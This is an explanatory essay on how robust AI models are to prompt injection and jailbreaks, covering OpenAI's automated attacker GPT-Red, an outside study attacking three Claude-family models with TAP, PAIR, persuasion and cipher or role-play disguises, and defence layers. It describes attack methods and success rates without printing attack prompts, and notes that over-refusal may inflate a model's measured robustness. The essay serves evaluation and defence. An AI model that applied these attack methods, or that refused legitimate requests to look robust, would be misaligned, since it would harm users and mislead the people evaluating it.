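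OpenAI used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, then added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the entire agentic coding domain. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. It also resisted every attack in a set that people had written in 2025, but those prompts were replayed.

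Failure rates are lower for attacks that GPT-Red made for the new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the model's other two versions, Terra and Luna.

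OpenAI's rates are averages over attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those mostly fail.

GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. An attacker trained the same way against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

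It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red. OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker in training from GPT-5.2 onward according to the paper, or from GPT-5.3 according to its post, so the most recent model trained without it is several releases old and differs in many other ways. OpenAI says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the model didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests, but the post gives no figures for either claim.

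GPT-Red can also be used to attack a model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues built tasks in which it steers a conversation from harmless help, such as debugging software, to forbidden help, such as writing malware. But the attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training are prompt injections, so GPT-5.6's results are not evidence about adversarial training for refusals.

### An outside test of three Claude models

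An outside researcher ran the largest recent test of refusals in a product. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. He had access only to the models' text output, so the test doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained them. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as one user of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, but the citation doesn't establish which training methods Anthropic used for these three models.

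The attacks included TAP and PAIR, which rewrite a request based on the model's answers, and a persuasion attack that rewrites it once without using any answers. Other attacks applied fixed changes to the request, such as ciphers and role-play templates. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

| Measure (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
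|---|---|---|---|
| TAP success | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR success (incomplete runs) | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
| Persuasion success | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises, success | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| TAP and persuasion prompts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP success among prompts with a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion success among prompts with a reply | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

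Fixed disguises hardly ever worked in almost 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Franco concludes that adaptive attacks dominate the remaining failures. This is true of the first two models, where TAP and PAIR produced 76% and 92% of the confirmed successes, but only partly true of Fable 5.1, where TAP produced 53% and the rest came from persuasion, which isn't adaptive. Just over half of TAP's successes against each Fable model came in the first of its three rounds. In the usual form of TAP, the attacker writes its first-round prompts before seeing any answers, so rewriting the request well may matter more than adapting to the model.

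Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the TAP and persuasion prompts, and its advantage under TAP nearly disappears among prompts that got a reply. Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but a filter in front of the model could also produce them, and a tester who sees only the output can't tell which happened. The study also has no test of harmless requests, so some of Fable 5's low failure rate may come from over-refusal.

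The persuasion result is harder to explain away, since Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 even on prompts that both kinds of filtering would have let the model answer. An important doubt remains because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later than Fable 5 and used a newer attacker model. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised TAP's success rate just as much, and it didn't rise that much. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the newer attacker may be better specifically at writing persuasive prose. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but he hasn't done so.

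If the regression is real, robustness to jailbreaks doesn't reliably improve from one release to the next. It also improved for some kinds of request and worsened for others, which an average over all requests hides. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, while the combined success rate on requests about psychological manipulation reached 45.6% for the newer model.

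### Size and robustness in seven open models

Part of a product's robustness could come from its size, though larger models are not always more robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 250 fixed prompts each. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, gave harmful or partly harmful answers 30.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Mistral-7B, 17.2% for Llama-3-8B, and 20.0% for the largest, Phi-4-14B.

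The researchers conclude that model size doesn't predict robustness, but they tested only seven models and could easily have missed a real effect. The rank correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64 (p = 0.12), and with so few models it would have had to reach about −0.79 to count as significant. In this sample, larger models tended to be more robust. The results do show that models of similar size can differ enormously. Among models with seven or eight billion weights, attack success rates ranged from 17.2% to 62.0%, and these models differ in their training as well as their developers.

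The results depended heavily on the judge. A simple judge that searched for refusal phrases gave Llama-3.1-8B an attack success rate of 40.8%, while a language model reading the answers gave 18.4%. The simple judge recognised "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and Llama-3.1 often writes a curly one. The language-model judge counted 62.3% of answers to disguised requests as harmful or partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. Nobody has yet checked its labels thoroughly against human ones. Different standards for harm, as well as much stronger models, may therefore explain most of the gap between this 62.3% and Franco's near-zero rate for disguises.

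### Which layer stopped the attack

A product can stop an attack at several points. Xu and colleagues distinguish defences that screen the prompt, add safety instructions to the system message, fine-tune the model, intervene during generation, or check the finished answer. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, and it may itself combine supervised refusals, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. We can't tell from a low attack success rate for the whole product which of these methods stopped the attacks.

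The other layers of defense can have large effects. Niloy and Rahaman added a system message reminding the model to refuse harmful requests however they were phrased. Without any training, this reduced successful attacks from 10 to 2 out of 20 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. These counts come from the faulty phrase-matching judge, and the effect on harmless requests is unknown, but the results are consistent with the large effect of the warning in Gemini. Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model check the first copy's answers, which lowered the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

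A developer also can't work out the effect of training by subtracting the effect of the other safeguards, because a safeguard's effect depends on the model behind it. On fixed prompts, most of the safeguards that Guo and colleagues tried made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. After adversarial training, the same safeguards helped much less, and some made the model less robust. Each version of the model therefore needs testing with the safeguards on and off.

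Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against indirect injection without system-level safeguards, so the test measured the model itself. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require a second GPT-5.6 trained the same way, but with ordinary refusals and fixed attacks in place of adversarial training. Such a comparison is affordable for a model with 8 billion weights, but no developer has reported one for a flagship product.

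All these product tests also used only text or image attacks. Outsiders can't edit the activations of a model whose weights are private, and none of these studies fine-tuned the finished model to test whether it stayed safe. So a commercial model that resists GPT-Red or TAP may lose its refusals as quickly as the open models did if someone obtains its weights.
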